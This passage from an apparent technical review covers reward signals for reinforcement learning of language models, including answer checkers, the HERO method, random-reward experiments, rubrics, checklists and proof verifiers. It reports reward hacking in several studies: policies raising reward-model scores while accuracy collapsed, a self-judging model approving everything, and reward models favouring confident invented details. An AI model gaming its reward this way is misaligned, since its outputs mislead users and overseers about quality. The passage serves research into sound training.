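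The reward model improved the reasoning even though it had learned only from final answers. Its predictions agreed with human verdicts on individual steps 85% of the time, but with the final-answer labels only 77% of the time. Uesato and colleagues suspect that recognising a sound step is easier for a model than working out the answer internally. They warn that this may not hold in domains other than mathematics, where wrong steps may be more likely to be rewarded. The trace error rates are also imprecise. The 12.4% figure would be 2.1% if a solution counted as wrong only when both annotators objected, and 22.8% if one objection were enough.

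In this experiment, there were only five rounds, and the researchers retrained the reward model on the policy's latest solutions after each one, so the policy had little opportunity to exploit a fixed set of errors. Repeated retraining takes substantial resources in a run of thousands of steps. *DeepSeek-R1* gives this as a reason for avoiding learned reward models on reasoning tasks, along with the reward hacking that DeepSeek had observed. According to the account of DeepSeek's decision in *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), rewarding individual steps is also difficult because it is hard to define a step in general reasoning and to judge whether an intermediate step is correct.

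DeepSeek also published an example of reward hacking, in which the policy's reward from the helpfulness reward model rose during training while its performance on Codeforces, a programming-contest site, fell. DeepSeek therefore used preference rewards only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in R1's final stage of reinforcement learning. But the helpfulness reward model was trained on non-reasoning questions, so this result is weak evidence about a reward model built to judge mathematics.

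### What answer checkers miss and what they wrongly accept

Using the answer key requires a checker that can recognise a correct answer in an unexpected form. In *Hybrid Reinforcement*, a paper from Meta and the University of Wisconsin–Madison, Tao, Kulikov and colleagues (2025) tested several checkers on 750 answers that three models gave to 250 problems. The checkers included three rule-based programs, a small language model trained to check answers, and AceMath-7B-RM, a reward model for mathematics. The reward model gives a score instead of a verdict, so they tried several cutoffs for counting an answer as correct.

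| Checker | Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Rule-based: math_reward | 10.1% | 0.3% |
| Rule-based: math_verify, standalone library | 38.6% | 1.6% |
| Rule-based: math_verify, version in the verl training software | 68.4% | 0.0% |
| Trained language-model checker | 49.5% | 6.3% |
| Reward model, pass mark 1 | 91.7% | 46.4% |
| Reward model, pass mark 3 | 84.2% | 33.5% |
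| Reward model, pass mark 7 | 62.4% | 18.1% |

The rule-based programs rarely accepted a wrong answer, but even the best rejected almost a third of the correct ones. The strictest program failed answers over punctuation or a missing box around the result. Others made errors when an answer listed the members of a set in a different order, or when several pairs of numbers were valid. Language models are more flexible, which leads them to accept wrong answers. OpenAI's o3, acting as a checker, recognised a family of solutions written with different symbols, but also accepted a set that was only partly correct.

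The noise calculation in the previous section depends on the gap between the two columns, which is 0.68 for the best rule-based program and 0.51 for the reward model at its best pass mark. By that measure, the program gives the better training signal even on these problems, many of which were chosen for the benchmark because rules tend to fail on them. Its errors are also safer to train on, because a policy can avoid a false fail by writing its answer in a more standard form.

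### Grading within pass and fail

Tao and colleagues combined the two signals in a method called HERO (Hybrid Ensemble Reward Optimization). A rule-based verifier first sorts the attempts at a problem into passes and fails. The reward model then ranks the attempts within each of those two sets, but its scores can move a reward only slightly. If $r$ is an attempt's reward-model score, HERO rescales it within its set,

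$$s = \frac{r - \min r}{\max r - \min r}$$

and sets the reward to

$$\hat{r} = \begin{cases} -\alpha + 2\alpha s & \text{if the attempt fails} \\ 1 - \beta + 2\beta s & \text{if the attempt passes} \end{cases}$$

For problems that are easy to verify, $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are both 0.05, so failed attempts receive rewards between −0.05 and 0.05, and passing attempts receive rewards between 0.95 and 1.05. Suppose three attempts fail, with reward-model scores of 2, 6 and 10, and two pass, with scores of 5 and 9. The failed attempts receive −0.05, 0 and 0.05, and the passing attempts receive 0.95 and 1.05. The failed attempt that scored 10 has the highest reward-model score of the five but still receives far less reward than either passing attempt.

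The protection is weaker when every attempt fails, because GRPO rescales even differences this small into full-size advantages. The direction of training then depends only on how the reward model ranks answers that the verifier has rejected.

HERO also gives more weight to problems where the reward model's scores vary widely. With $\sigma$ for the standard deviation of the scores on one problem and $\bar{\sigma}$ for its running average, the weight is

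$$w = w_{\min} + \frac{w_{\max} - w_{\min}}{1 + e^{-k(\sigma - \bar{\sigma})}}$$

The paper's main text gives a range of 0.5 to 2 for the weight, and its appendix gives 0.4 to 3. The weight multiplies every reward for a problem equally, so the standard form of GRPO would cancel it when dividing by the standard deviation. The weight can have an effect only if training omits that division or applies the weight afterwards. With the weights added, accuracy on HardVerify-Math rose from 69.4% to 73.2%, a gain of about ten of the benchmark's 250 problems. Chance could easily produce a gap of this size.

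The main experiment started from Qwen3-4B, a small open model from Alibaba, after brief fine-tuning on its own correct solutions. The fine-tuned model scored 48.2% on four benchmarks with easily checked answers and 47.1% on two with answers that are hard for a program to match, where GPT-4o compared the answers with the key. Tao and colleagues then trained copies of this model on 2,000 problems each, using the reward model alone, the verifier alone or HERO.

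| Training problems | Test problems | Reward model only | Verifier only | HERO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy to verify | Easy to verify | 56.4 | 58.3 | 62.0 |
| Easy to verify | Hard to verify | 54.6 | 57.1 | 66.3 |
| Hard to verify | Easy to verify | 55.1 | 47.4 | 56.8 |
| Hard to verify | Hard to verify | 53.7 | 54.2 | 56.5 |
| Mixed | Easy to verify | 55.1 | 56.1 | 58.8 |
| Mixed | Hard to verify | 54.0 | 58.9 | 64.1 |

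HERO came first in every row. Between the two single signals, the verifier beat the reward model in five rows out of six. It lost badly in the third, where training on hard-to-verify problems left the policy slightly below its starting score on easy ones. (The reward model's results on all four easy benchmarks are identical for hard and mixed training, which suggests a copying error.)

Here, "hard to verify" means that a problem has a known answer but it is difficult to check whether a generated answer matches it. Tao and colleagues built the hard-to-verify training set from problems where a generated answer failed the rule-based check. Wrong answers also fail that check, so the set probably contains many problems that were too difficult for the model. That would leave the verifier-only policy with many groups in which every answer failed. Even with HERO, training on easy-to-verify problems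 gave better results than training on hard-to-verify ones, including on the hard-to-verify tests.

HERO's advantage may come partly from grading quality and partly from accepting correct answers that the rules reject. Tao and colleagues also trained a policy with a prompted LLM judge, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, that gave only a pass or fail. After training on easy-to-verify problems, this policy scored 62.5% on the hard tests, compared with 57.1% for the rule-based verifier and 66.3% for HERO. With mixed training it scored 63.3%, within a point of HERO. A more flexible pass-or-fail check therefore achieves much of the improvement on hard-to-match answers, but it does not explain HERO's lead on the easy benchmarks, where the judge-trained policy scored 58.1% and HERO 62.0%.

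The boundary between pass and fail seems essential. When Tao and colleagues added the two signals, using three weightings, the policy scored 60.2% to 61.4% on HardVerify-Math, about the same as the 61.0% with the verifier alone. HERO scored 73.2%. In a separate test, grading only the failed attempts and giving every pass the same reward raised accuracy on hard-to-verify problems from 62.2% to 68.4%. A reward model ten times as large brought no clear further gain.

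When training on the hard-to-verify problems used only the reward model, the average reward score rose from below 5 to over 30 in the first 100 steps. But accuracy on MATH-500, a benchmark of 500 competition-style problems, fell from about 75% at step 50 to below 20% at step 100 and almost zero by step 150. With easy-to-verify training problems, accuracy settled at about 80%. The policy that produced the third and fourth rows of the table scored 79.6% on MATH-500, so those results presumably come from before accuracy fell. Because the reward model's score kept rising, choosing when to stop training required problems with known answers.

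### A comparison in which pass or fail won

*The Good, The Bad, and The Hybrid* (Sahoo, 2025) found that adding a graded reward made results worse. Sahoo trained four copies of Qwen3-4B on 1,000 GSM8K problems for 200 steps. The copy with a pass-or-fail reward, plus a small bonus for formatting, solved 40 of 100 test problems. The copy with a graded reward solved 28. Two hybrids solved 33 each, one shifting gradually from pass-or-fail to graded reward and the other doing the reverse. Sahoo ran each version only once, so the seven-problem gap between pass-or-fail and the hybrids could be chance, but the direction of that gap conflicts with HERO's results.

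The graded reward was a handwritten formula rather than a learned model. It combined closeness to the right number with how predictable the text was, how long the reasoning was and whether the reasoning matched the answer. If the right answer was 100, an answer of 99 would get at least 99% of the correctness score, even though a near miss in arithmetic can come from completely wrong reasoning. The policy quickly improved the easy components, such as predictability, but had difficulty improving correctness. Sahoo's hybrids also allowed high scores on other components to offset a wrong answer. In this respect they are closer to Tao and colleagues' simple weighted sums, which did no better than the verifier alone, than to HERO.

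### Partial credit from a known solution

When the graded reward is accurate, the benefit can be large. Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on a single problem from the 2025 AIME. It asks how many pairs of whole numbers between −100 and 100 satisfy

$$12x^2 - xy - 6y^2 = 0$$

The left side factors into $(3x + 2y)(4x - 3y)$. The first factor is zero for 67 pairs and the second for 51, and both counts include (0, 0), so the answer is 67 + 51 − 1 = 117.

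The sparse reward was 1 for the correct answer, 117, and 0 for anything else. The dense reward used a process reward model, a 32-billion-parameter LLM judge that checked the solution for five milestones. These were worth 0.05, 0.05, 0.10, 0.15 and 0.25, with the largest value for subtracting the double-counted pair. Later milestones were worth more so that the policy would not learn to reach only the early ones. The dense reward gave 1 for the correct answer and 0.6 for the near miss 118, with penalties for repetition and for leaving out the answer box.

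Before training, the model solved the problem in 3.9% of attempts. Training with the sparse reward raised this to 10.2%, and training with the dense reward raised it to 92.2%. Clay and colleagues also made a version that almost never gave the right answer, by training the model to avoid it. That version stayed at 0% under both rewards, although its average dense reward rose to about 0.6, which is the reward for the near miss and also for reaching all five milestones without the right answer. The policy may have learned to get nearly all the available partial credit and then stopped improving.

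The result shows how much a pass-or-fail reward can waste on a problem the model rarely solves. It doesn't show that learned reward models would help on new problems, because the researchers built the milestones from the known solution and tested the model on the same problem it trained on. The sparse reward also gave some signal at the start, because at a success rate of 3.9%, about 27% of groups of eight attempts contain a success. In a companion task that required a particular film quotation, Qwen2-7B started at a similar 3.5% and reached 99.9% with a sparse reward, after a plateau of about 40 steps.

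The quotation task also shows a limit to partial credit, which helped when the right behaviour was rare but did not create it when it was absent. The dense reward measured how many single-character changes separated the output from the quotation. Qwen3-1.7B rose from about 0.5% to 48.8% with the dense reward and to 10.0% with the sparse one. Qwen3-8B never produced the quotation before training and stayed at 0% with either reward. When Clay and colleagues first taught the 1.7B model to produce the quotation sometimes, the sparse reward worked better than the dense one, probably because the dense reward also gave credit for close approximations.

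### Where to spend problems that have answers

Dense feedback can also come from another model that has already learned from outcomes. In *Beyond GRPO and On-Policy Distillation*, Sang, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied how to use a limited set of checkable problems to train a good small model. The obvious method is to train the small model on them with a pass-or-fail reward. The alternative they studied is to train a larger teacher model that way, then use the teacher to train the small model, called the student.

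The student first learns to predict the teacher's solutions. It then writes its own, and the teacher scores every token. In simplified form, the score is

$$\log \frac{\pi_{\text{teacher}}(\text{token})}{\pi_{\text{student}}(\text{token})}$$

A token that the teacher gives probability 0.6 and the student gives probability 0.3 scores about +0.69. If the probabilities are swapped, it scores about −0.69. This reward is dense, but it measures agreement with the teacher and involves no model of human preferences.

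In experiments by Sang and colleagues, a 1.7-billion-parameter student trained directly on outcomes scored 75.9% on MATH-500 and 19.8% on the 2024 AIME. A student of the same size that learned from an 8-billion-parameter teacher scored 79.3% and 25.2%. That teacher had itself been trained on outcomes. When the same teacher was used without that training, the student scored only 71.5% on MATH-500. The three methods ranked in the same order with Llama models on mathematics and with Qwen2.5 models on programming. The dense signal was valuable here because it passed on what a stronger model had learned from sparse, measured rewards.

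Outcome rewards helped the student too, once the teacher had prepared it. In another experiment, Sang and colleagues used half the problems for the teacher's part of the process, which brought the student to 75.4%. Training the student on outcomes from the other half raised this to 78.5%, while extra training on the problems already used raised it only to 75.7%. These comparisons hold the number of checkable problems fixed but not the amount of compute, and training the larger teacher takes more compute.

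### Improvement from random rewards

All these results rely on accuracy after training, and accuracy can rise even when the reward contains no information. Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO on several deliberately poor rewards. The model's accuracy on MATH-500 was 49.4% before this training.

| Reward given for | Gain on MATH-500, percentage points |
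|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
| The model's most common answer before training | 27.1 |
| A particular wrong answer | 24.1 |
| Nothing: a coin toss decides | 21.4 |
| Putting any answer in a box | 13.8 |

Some of these rewards still carry information. The wrong answers were ones the model commonly gave, so Shao and colleagues suggest that many were close to the truth and came from largely sound reasoning. The coin-toss reward carries no information, yet it produced almost three-quarters of the gain from rewarding correct answers.

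The improvement under random rewards seems to involve the model's existing tendency to write Python code in its solutions. Before training, 65% of its solutions included code, although it could not run the code and had to predict the output itself. These solutions were correct more often than those written only in ordinary language. Under random rewards, the share with code rose to over 90%, and accuracy rose with it.

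Random rewards should push this habit up as often as down. In the revised version of their paper, Shao and colleagues attribute the imbalance to clipping, a feature of GRPO that limits how far an update can move each token's probability. Suppose the limit is 20% in either direction. A token with a probability of 0.9 has an upper limit of 1.08, which it can never reach, and a lower limit of 0.72, below which downward pushes have no effect. Random pushes therefore tend to make common tokens more common. When the researchers removed clipping, accuracy drifted up or down by chance instead of improving steadily. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) similarly concludes that clipped training on random rewards mainly changes how varied a model's outputs are.

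Memorised answers may also contribute. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) attributes unreliable results of this kind to benchmark problems in the models' original training data, and *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) traces the gains to shortcuts inside the network that retrieve memorised answers. Comparing older and newer problems helps check this explanation. On the 2024 AIME, correct rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy by 15.3 points and random ones by 10.2. On the 2025 AIME, whose problems appeared after the models' training data ended, correct rewards were clearly better, and the poor rewards changed accuracy by between −0.4 and +4.5 points.

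Shao and colleagues found that random rewards almost never helped other models, from the Llama and OLMo families, and sometimes harmed them. Clay and colleagues then varied the training questions. Training with random rewards on 100 mathematics problems improved Qwen2.5-Math-7B, as before, but training with them on 10,000 varied user requests improved its score only slightly on one mathematics benchmark and lowered it on another. They argue that narrow training strengthens whatever a model already tends to do, which helps if the tendency is good. This explanation can't be complete, because the same kind of narrow training reduced an OLMo model's score on GSM8K from 86% to about 32%.

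Some of the gain may not require training. *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, a follow-up by the same group, reports that a meaningless prompt improved Qwen2.5-Math-7B's MATH-500 score by 19.4% compared with the default prompt. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argue that reinforcement learning should at least beat careful prompting of the untrained model before researchers credit it with improving reasoning.

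These findings suggest that any comparison of rewards should include a copy trained on random rewards, a model from another family, test problems newer than the model, and a well-prompted baseline. Shao and colleagues' own experiments show that correct rewards can help even under such controls. Correct rewards improved models that gained nothing from random rewards, and they still improved Qwen2.5-Math-7B when the researchers withheld the reward from any solution containing Python.

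Some of the comparisons earlier in this section meet these standards better than others. Differences between copies of one model are more informative than gains over the starting point, since training can improve every copy by strengthening its habits. Sang and colleagues' untrained teacher is a strong control because it went through the same procedure and produced a worse student. HERO also beat the verifier alone on a second model, OctoThinker-8B, by 2.3 to 6.8 points. But HERO's four easy-to-verify benchmarks are older than Qwen3, and Tao and colleagues did not include a random reward among their main baselines.

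The most useful control for HERO would be to shuffle the reward model's scores among the passing attempts and, separately, among the failing ones. The rewards would keep the same sizes but lose any information about quality within each set. This matters most in groups where all the attempts fail, because clipping could then make even random score differences reinforce the model's existing habits. If shuffled scores worked as well as real ones, HERO's advantage would come from having some signal in such groups, rather than from the information in the reward model's scores.

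## Graders for work that has no answer key

Developers can use an answer key to check whether training has improved a model, even when the reward came from a judge. Medical advice, short stories and proofs in ordinary mathematical prose have no answer key. Developers usually substitute a reward model trained on people's preferences, but they may not know what it rewards. Researchers have therefore looked for rewards that people can inspect more easily.

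### What reward models had learned from preferences

In *Interpreting Black Box Reward Models*, Sodhi, Li and colleagues (2026) translated some of OpenAI's reward models into written criteria. Their method, ARGO, trains a language model to write rubrics. An LLM judge applies each rubric to pairs of answers, and the rubric scores well if the judge's preferences match those of the reward model. Reinforcement learning then makes the language model more likely to write rubrics like those that scored well.

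One reward model had learned from people similar to ordinary ChatGPT users. A top-scoring rubric for it put relevance first and concrete deliverables, such as code, lists and names, second, describing them as "highly valued even if minor inaccuracies". Accuracy came fourth. The rubric also favoured answers that accept the user's premise and sound confident, and penalised declining to guess. The rubric for another reward model, which had learned from experts who knew OpenAI's policies better, gave more weight to accuracy and penalised invented details. A third reward model, trained on people's choices between web pages, gave a higher score to a page with a better layout even though some of its buttons did not work.

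A policy trained on the first of these reward models could raise its reward by delivering exactly what a user asked for and making up some of the details. Sodhi and colleagues point out this risk but did not train a policy to test it. Their rubrics also describe the reward models imperfectly. For the first model, the judge matched about 76% of its verdicts on new pairs. The two groups of people also saw different prompts and answers, so the differences between their reward models may not come only from what each group values.

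### Rubrics and checklists

With a rubric reward, developers fix the criteria before training, so they can put accuracy first if they want to. Criteria come in two main forms, according to Chen, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*: analytic rubrics grade each quality on a scale, and atomic rubrics ask only yes-or-no questions. If criterion $j$ has weight $w_j$ and the judge gives it a score $c_j$ between 0 and 1, the usual reward is the weighted average:

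$$r = \frac{\sum_j w_j c_j}{\sum_j w_j}$$

Suppose a question about a medicine has three criteria: giving the right dose (weight 3), explaining the main risk (weight 2) and avoiding jargon (weight 1). An answer with the right dose, a partial explanation and a lot of jargon scores 1, 0.5 and 0. Its reward is (3 × 1 + 2 × 0.5 + 1 × 0) / 6, or about 0.67. An answer with the wrong dose that fully meets the other two criteria still earns 0.5, so a developer who considers a wrong dose unacceptable also needs a rule that rejects any answer containing one.

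Writing criteria by hand for tens of thousands of prompts takes too long, so a language model usually writes them. For *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) gave OpenAI models a question with a reference answer and asked for a list of criteria, each labelled essential, important, optional or pitfall. One question concerns a patient with dangerously acidic blood. A standard formula gives 780 units of bicarbonate, but the reference answer recommends only about 150 in the first four hours, because correcting the acidity too fast is risky. The essential criteria are using the formula and recommending about 150 units, both of which a judge can check without knowing much medicine.

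Errors in a question can carry over into the rubric. Another question in the paper asks how "immulcifiers" (probably a misspelling of emulsifiers) affect solubility. The reference answer is one sentence and does not mention them, yet the rubric lists an explanation of immulcifiers as important. A policy would get a higher reward for explaining these nonexistent substances than for pointing out the mistake.

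HealthBench is a set of medical conversations with criteria written by doctors. Gunjal and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 3,500 of its prompts, using rewards from GPT-4o-mini, and tested it on 1,000 others.

| Training method | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Imitating expert answers, no reward | 20.4% |
| Judge rates the answer from 1 to 10 | 23.9% |
| The same, but the judge also sees a reference answer | 31.7% |
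| Rubric written without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| Rubric written from a reference answer | 35.9% |
| Rubric written by people | 34.8% |

The best rubric beat the plain rating by 12.0 points. Showing the judge a reference answer accounts for 7.8 of those points, and turning that reference into a rubric added the other 4.2. In a larger experiment with about 20,000 prompts in each field, rubrics beat the plain rating by up to 31% in relative terms on HealthBench and 7% on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions. These comparisons involve only prompted judges, so they do not show that rubrics beat a trained reward model.

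The weights seem to matter less than the criteria. Removing the importance labels raised the score from 37.2% to 38.8%, though the difference may be noise, since what appears to be the same full-rubric setup scored 35.9% in the table above. The best results also came from showing the judge the whole rubric and asking for one rating, without using the formula. A fixed list of generic criteria did worse than criteria written for each prompt.

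*Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (Viswanathan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) compares trained reward models with checklists written for 130,000 real user requests. The researchers collected answers of varying quality to each request, then asked a language model to list the ways an answer could fail and how much each one mattered. A larger model, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, scored every item 25 times, and the researchers averaged the scores. When a program could check an item exactly, such as whether a word appears three times, they averaged in its result too. They also added to every checklist the criterion that the answer respond directly to the request, because early policies sometimes described an answer instead of giving it.

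Viswanathan and colleagues used these scores to label one of two answers as better, and trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on the labelled pairs. They repeated the procedure with labels from two leading reward models, Skywork and ArmoRM, and from the same large judge without a checklist.

| Benchmark | Before training | Skywork | ArmoRM | Judge without checklist | Checklist |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | 77.3 | 76.0 | 76.0 | 75.2 | 78.6 |
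| FollowBench, all constraints met | 71.4 | 69.5 | 70.4 | 70.3 | 75.3 |
| InFoBench | 78.1 | 82.0 | 83.5 | 76.1 | 84.1 |
| Arena-Hard | 51.3 | 55.1 | 50.8 | 51.0 | 54.6 |
| AlpacaEval, adjusted for length | 36.2 | 41.5 | 38.1 | 33.4 | 37.1 |

Checklists were the only signal that improved all five scores, but the paper's title overstates the result. The first three benchmarks test whether answers meet explicit requirements, which a checklist spells out. Skywork did better on the last two, which use everyday requests. The advantage also depended on the starting model. With the base version of Qwen2.5-7B, checklists raised the FollowBench score from 38.8 to 51.7, but training it to imitate existing conversations raised the score to 55.8.

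Both reward models picked the preferred answer more often than checklists did in most categories of RewardBench, a standard test of reward models. On its reasoning questions, Skywork was right 98.1% of the time and the checklist method 88.5%. Viswanathan and colleagues connect this to Razin and colleagues' finding that a more accurate reward model is not necessarily better for training.

In *Soft-SVeRL*, Dash, Clavier and colleagues (2026) measured how much is lost by training with a judged checklist instead of exact checking. They used instructions that a program can check, such as length limits and required keywords. They trained Command R7B, a small model from Cohere, on checklists written by DeepSeek-R1 and judged by GPT-OSS-120B, and kept the exact program for the test. The IFEval score rose from 73.9% to 85.0%. Training on the program's verdicts instead raised it to 88.9%, so the judged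 checklist achieved about 74% of the gain from exact checking.

Most of the remaining gap in score came from writing the checklist. After 200 training steps, the model scored 84.0% with the generated checklist, 86.6% with the true list of requirements and the same judge, and 87.2% with the exact program. A perfect checklist therefore added 2.6 points, and a perfect judge added only another 0.6. The gap was much larger with a weak judge. When the untrained Command R7B judged with the same generated checklist, the score did not improve at all.

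Splitting a judgement into items also made it more accurate. In Rad and colleagues' theory, the signal left after the judge's errors is $1 - m - f$. This was 0.26 when GPT-OSS-120B judged whole responses and 0.57 when it judged single requirements, mainly because it rejected far fewer correct ones. Averaging $K$ judgements with independent errors also limits the variance of the noise to $1/(4K)$. But averaging can again give the wrong amount of reward, because an answer that meets nine criteria out of ten earns 0.9 even if the tenth is the one that matters.

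### Rewarding reasoning that makes a reference answer likely

If a good answer already exists, training can use it without a judge. The policy writes its reasoning, the training program puts the reference answer after it, and the reward depends on how probable the policy finds that answer. For a prompt $p$, reasoning $z$ and reference answer $a^*$, the method VeriFree, from *Reinforcing General Reasoning without Verifiers* (2025), uses the probability itself:

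$$R = \pi(a^* \mid p, z)$$

Suppose the reference answer is "117" and, after some reasoning, the policy would give that answer 60% of the time. A pass-or-fail check of one sampled answer gives 1 or 0 depending on the sample, while VeriFree always gives 0.6. If only one string counts as correct, the two rewards have the same average, but VeriFree's varies less randomly.

This works poorly for long answers, because the probability of a text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. If the policy gives each token of a 200-token answer a probability of 0.80, the whole answer gets about $4 \times 10^{-20}$. Better reasoning might raise each token to 0.85, but the product would still be only about $8 \times 10^{-15}$. *RLPR* (2025) instead averages the token probabilities, which gives 0.80 and 0.85. According to the survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026),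 RLPR also subtracts the score that the reference answer gets without the reasoning, so the policy is rewarded only for what its reasoning adds. Another remedy is to take the logarithm of the whole probability, which gives −44.6 and −32.5.

*Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning* (Kwiatkowski, Butt et al., 2026) compared these rewards on two small models. The table gives the results for Llama-3.2-3B. For proofs, the metric is perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts each token of the reference text. Lower is better, and a perplexity of 3 is equivalent to choosing evenly among three tokens.

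| Training | Accuracy on MATH | Perplexity on long proofs | Length of reasoning before proofs, tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 17.1% | 3.62 | 474 |
| Pass or fail | 42.7% | not reported | not reported |
| Probability (as in VeriFree) | 44.2% | 3.62 | 470 |
| Average token probability (as in RLPR) | 44.0% | 3.05 | 9 |
| Log-probability | 43.3% | 3.04 | 9 |
| Imitating the answers, no reasoning | 14.4% | 3.04 | 5 |

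On short answers, all the likelihood rewards matched or slightly beat the pass-or-fail check when accuracy was measured on the model's most likely output. With the usual random sampling, accuracy fell to 34.7% after log-probability training but stayed at 41.4% after pass-or-fail training. On long proofs, training on the plain probability produced no learning, as the arithmetic predicts. Training on log-probability did only as well as imitation and removed almost all of the reasoning.

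Kwiatkowski and colleagues found that shorter reasoning was correlated with a higher log-probability of the reference answer at the start of training, which would explain why training began to shorten the reasoning. Rewarding longer reasoning kept it from disappearing but made the results worse. They note that an earlier method, JEPO, eventually beat imitation on long answers, but with about ten times as much training.

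Even lower perplexity would not show that the model could write a valid proof, because perplexity measures only how well the model predicts the reference text. The reward also depends on how much the reasoning raises the likelihood of the reference proof, so reasoning that leads to a different correct proof may earn little.

### Critics and models that judge themselves

Some tasks have too many requirements to check every time. A biography may contain thirty factual statements, and a program may face any number of unusual inputs. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *RLAC*, start from the observation that an output is fully correct only if it passes its hardest test. They train a second language model, called the critic, to find that test. For a biography, the critic picks one statement that it expects to be wrong, and an outside checker compares it with Wikipedia. If the statement is wrong,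 the critic earns 1 and the policy 0; otherwise the policy earns 1 and the critic 0. With $R$ for the checker's verdict, the two models have opposite aims:

$$\max_{\text{policy}}\ \min_{\text{critic}}\ \mathbb{E}\left[R(\text{output}, \text{criterion chosen by the critic})\right]$$

A biography with 24 correct statements and three wrong ones would score 0.89 if the grader averaged over all statements, but under RLAC it scores 0 whenever the critic picks one of the three errors. As the policy improves, the critic has to learn to find the mistakes that remain.

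Before training, 65.3% of the statements in Qwen3-8B's eight-sentence biographies were correct. Training with the reward model ArmoRM raised this to 72.3%, and checking every statement during training raised it to 86.7%. Wu and colleagues reached 88.9% with RLAC, using about 77,000 checks instead of 439,000. The lead over exhaustive checking is small for a test on biographies of 50 people, so the saving in checks is the stronger result. RLAC also had the highest average scores in programming, with 9% of the training data that earlier methods used.

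The ArmoRM runs show a pattern similar to the one ARGO found. When Qwen3-4B wrote four-sentence biographies, training with ArmoRM raised the number of correct statements from 10.1 to 14.5, but also raised the number of wrong ones from 6.4 to 8.7. The policy learned to give more concrete detail but became hardly more reliable. RLAC cut the number of wrong statements to 3.0, which was possible because a claim about someone's birthplace can be checked against Wikipedia. There is no comparable way to check a critic's doubt that a research question is worth asking.

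When no other judge is available, a policy can grade its own answers. Dash and colleagues tried this, using the same weights to write answers and judge them against a checklist. The model could then raise its reward by writing better answers or by approving more of them, and ordinary training doesn't favor the first. The IFEval score fell from 73.9% to 55.1% in 400 steps as the judge moved towards answering yes to everything.

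Soft-SVeRL, the stabilised version, adds three things to the training:

- practice at judging, on examples with known labels;
- practice on the policy's recent answers, using only cases where repeated judgements mostly agree;
- a penalty for yes votes on answers that failed the checklist as a whole.

With eight votes on each item, the score rose to 77.0%. The same model reached 85.0% with GPT-OSS-120B as an outside judge, but that run lasted 500 steps rather than 100. The labelled examples also bring in outside information, so the model does not improve purely by judging itself.

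Freezing the judge is a simpler way to stop it from becoming more lenient. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) trains Qwen3-4B to write short fiction, using a frozen copy of the starting model as the judge. The judge compares pairs of stories on one criterion at a time, and a story's reward is the share of comparisons it wins. Every 100 steps, training adds a new criterion, which gets half the total weight while the older ones split the rest equally.

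The policy was still improving after 1,000 steps, while one trained on a fixed rubric levelled off within a few hundred. It won 73.9% of comparisons against the starting model when GPT-5.2 was the judge, while the fixed-rubric policy won 57.5%. Human readers preferred its stories to those of the starting model 70.5% of the time.

Dash and colleagues also used a frozen copy of the starting model as the judge and got no improvement, so freezing the judge isn't enough on its own. They asked it for a yes or no on each item, while Motwani and colleagues asked which of two stories was better. Comparing may be easier for a small model, as it is for people, but the tasks differed too much for these experiments to show whether it is.

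### Proofs and the graders of proofs

Unsound reasoning can still produce a correct final number, as the face-mask solution showed. Many theorems have no final number, so the argument is the only thing to grade.

Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, trained a language model to grade written proofs without a reference solution. They collected 17,503 problems from mathematics contests, had a model write proofs, and asked experts to grade a sample. A complete and rigorous proof scored 1, a sound proof with minor gaps 0.5 and a fundamentally flawed one 0. The verifier learned by reinforcement learning to list the problems in a proof and then give a score. If it predicted a score $s'$ and the expert's score was $s$, its reward was

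$$1 - |s' - s|$$

The verifier can still earn the full reward if it correctly scores a bad proof 0 but invents the reason. DeepSeek's researchers therefore had experts grade the verifier's comments and trained another model, the meta-verifier, to do the same by checking whether the listed problems exist and justify the score. They then multiplied the verifier's reward by the meta-verifier's grade, so that a correct score with an invented reason could earn nothing. The average quality of the comments rose from 0.85 to 0.96, although these figures come from the meta-verifier itself. The scores were as accurate as before.

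The verifier then supplied the reward for a policy that wrote proofs. The policy also had to assess its own work, and its reward was 0.76 times the proof's score plus 0.24 times a grade for the self-assessment. For a worthless proof, the policy received 0.24 if it rated the proof worthless and explained why, and 0 if it rated the proof perfect. For a proof worth 0.5, it received 0.62 in total if its self-assessment was accurate, and at most 0.50 if it rated the proof perfect.

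As the policy improves, its mistakes become harder to find, and the verifier needs new labelled examples. DeepSeek's researchers automated the labelling in the last two rounds of training. The verifier examined each new proof many times, and the meta-verifier checked every error it reported. If the meta-verifier confirmed enough of the reported errors supporting the lowest score, the proof received that score. If it confirmed none, the proof received a 1. The researchers report that these labels agreed well with expert judgement. But if the verifier always misses a type of error, a proof with only that flaw would enter the training data as correct, however many times the verifier examined it.

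The finished model solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition, where the best human score was 90. Experts graded these proofs, so the scores do not rely on the verifier used to train the model. The results depended on a large search, which started with 64 proofs of each problem and 64 analyses of each proof and ran for up to 16 rounds. The paper does not compare the model with a copy trained only on final answers, so it does not show how much the trained verifier contributed to the results.

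### What formal proof leaves to judgement

A proof written in a formal language such as Lean doesn't need a learned grader. Lean is a programming language in which a theorem is a precise statement and a proof is code that a computer can check. Lean's chief architect, de Moura (2026), stresses in the talk *Lean* that people need to trust only a small program, the kernel, and that others can check the proofs independently. Training can therefore use an outcome reward, because the kernel either accepts or rejects a proof, however persuasive its style.

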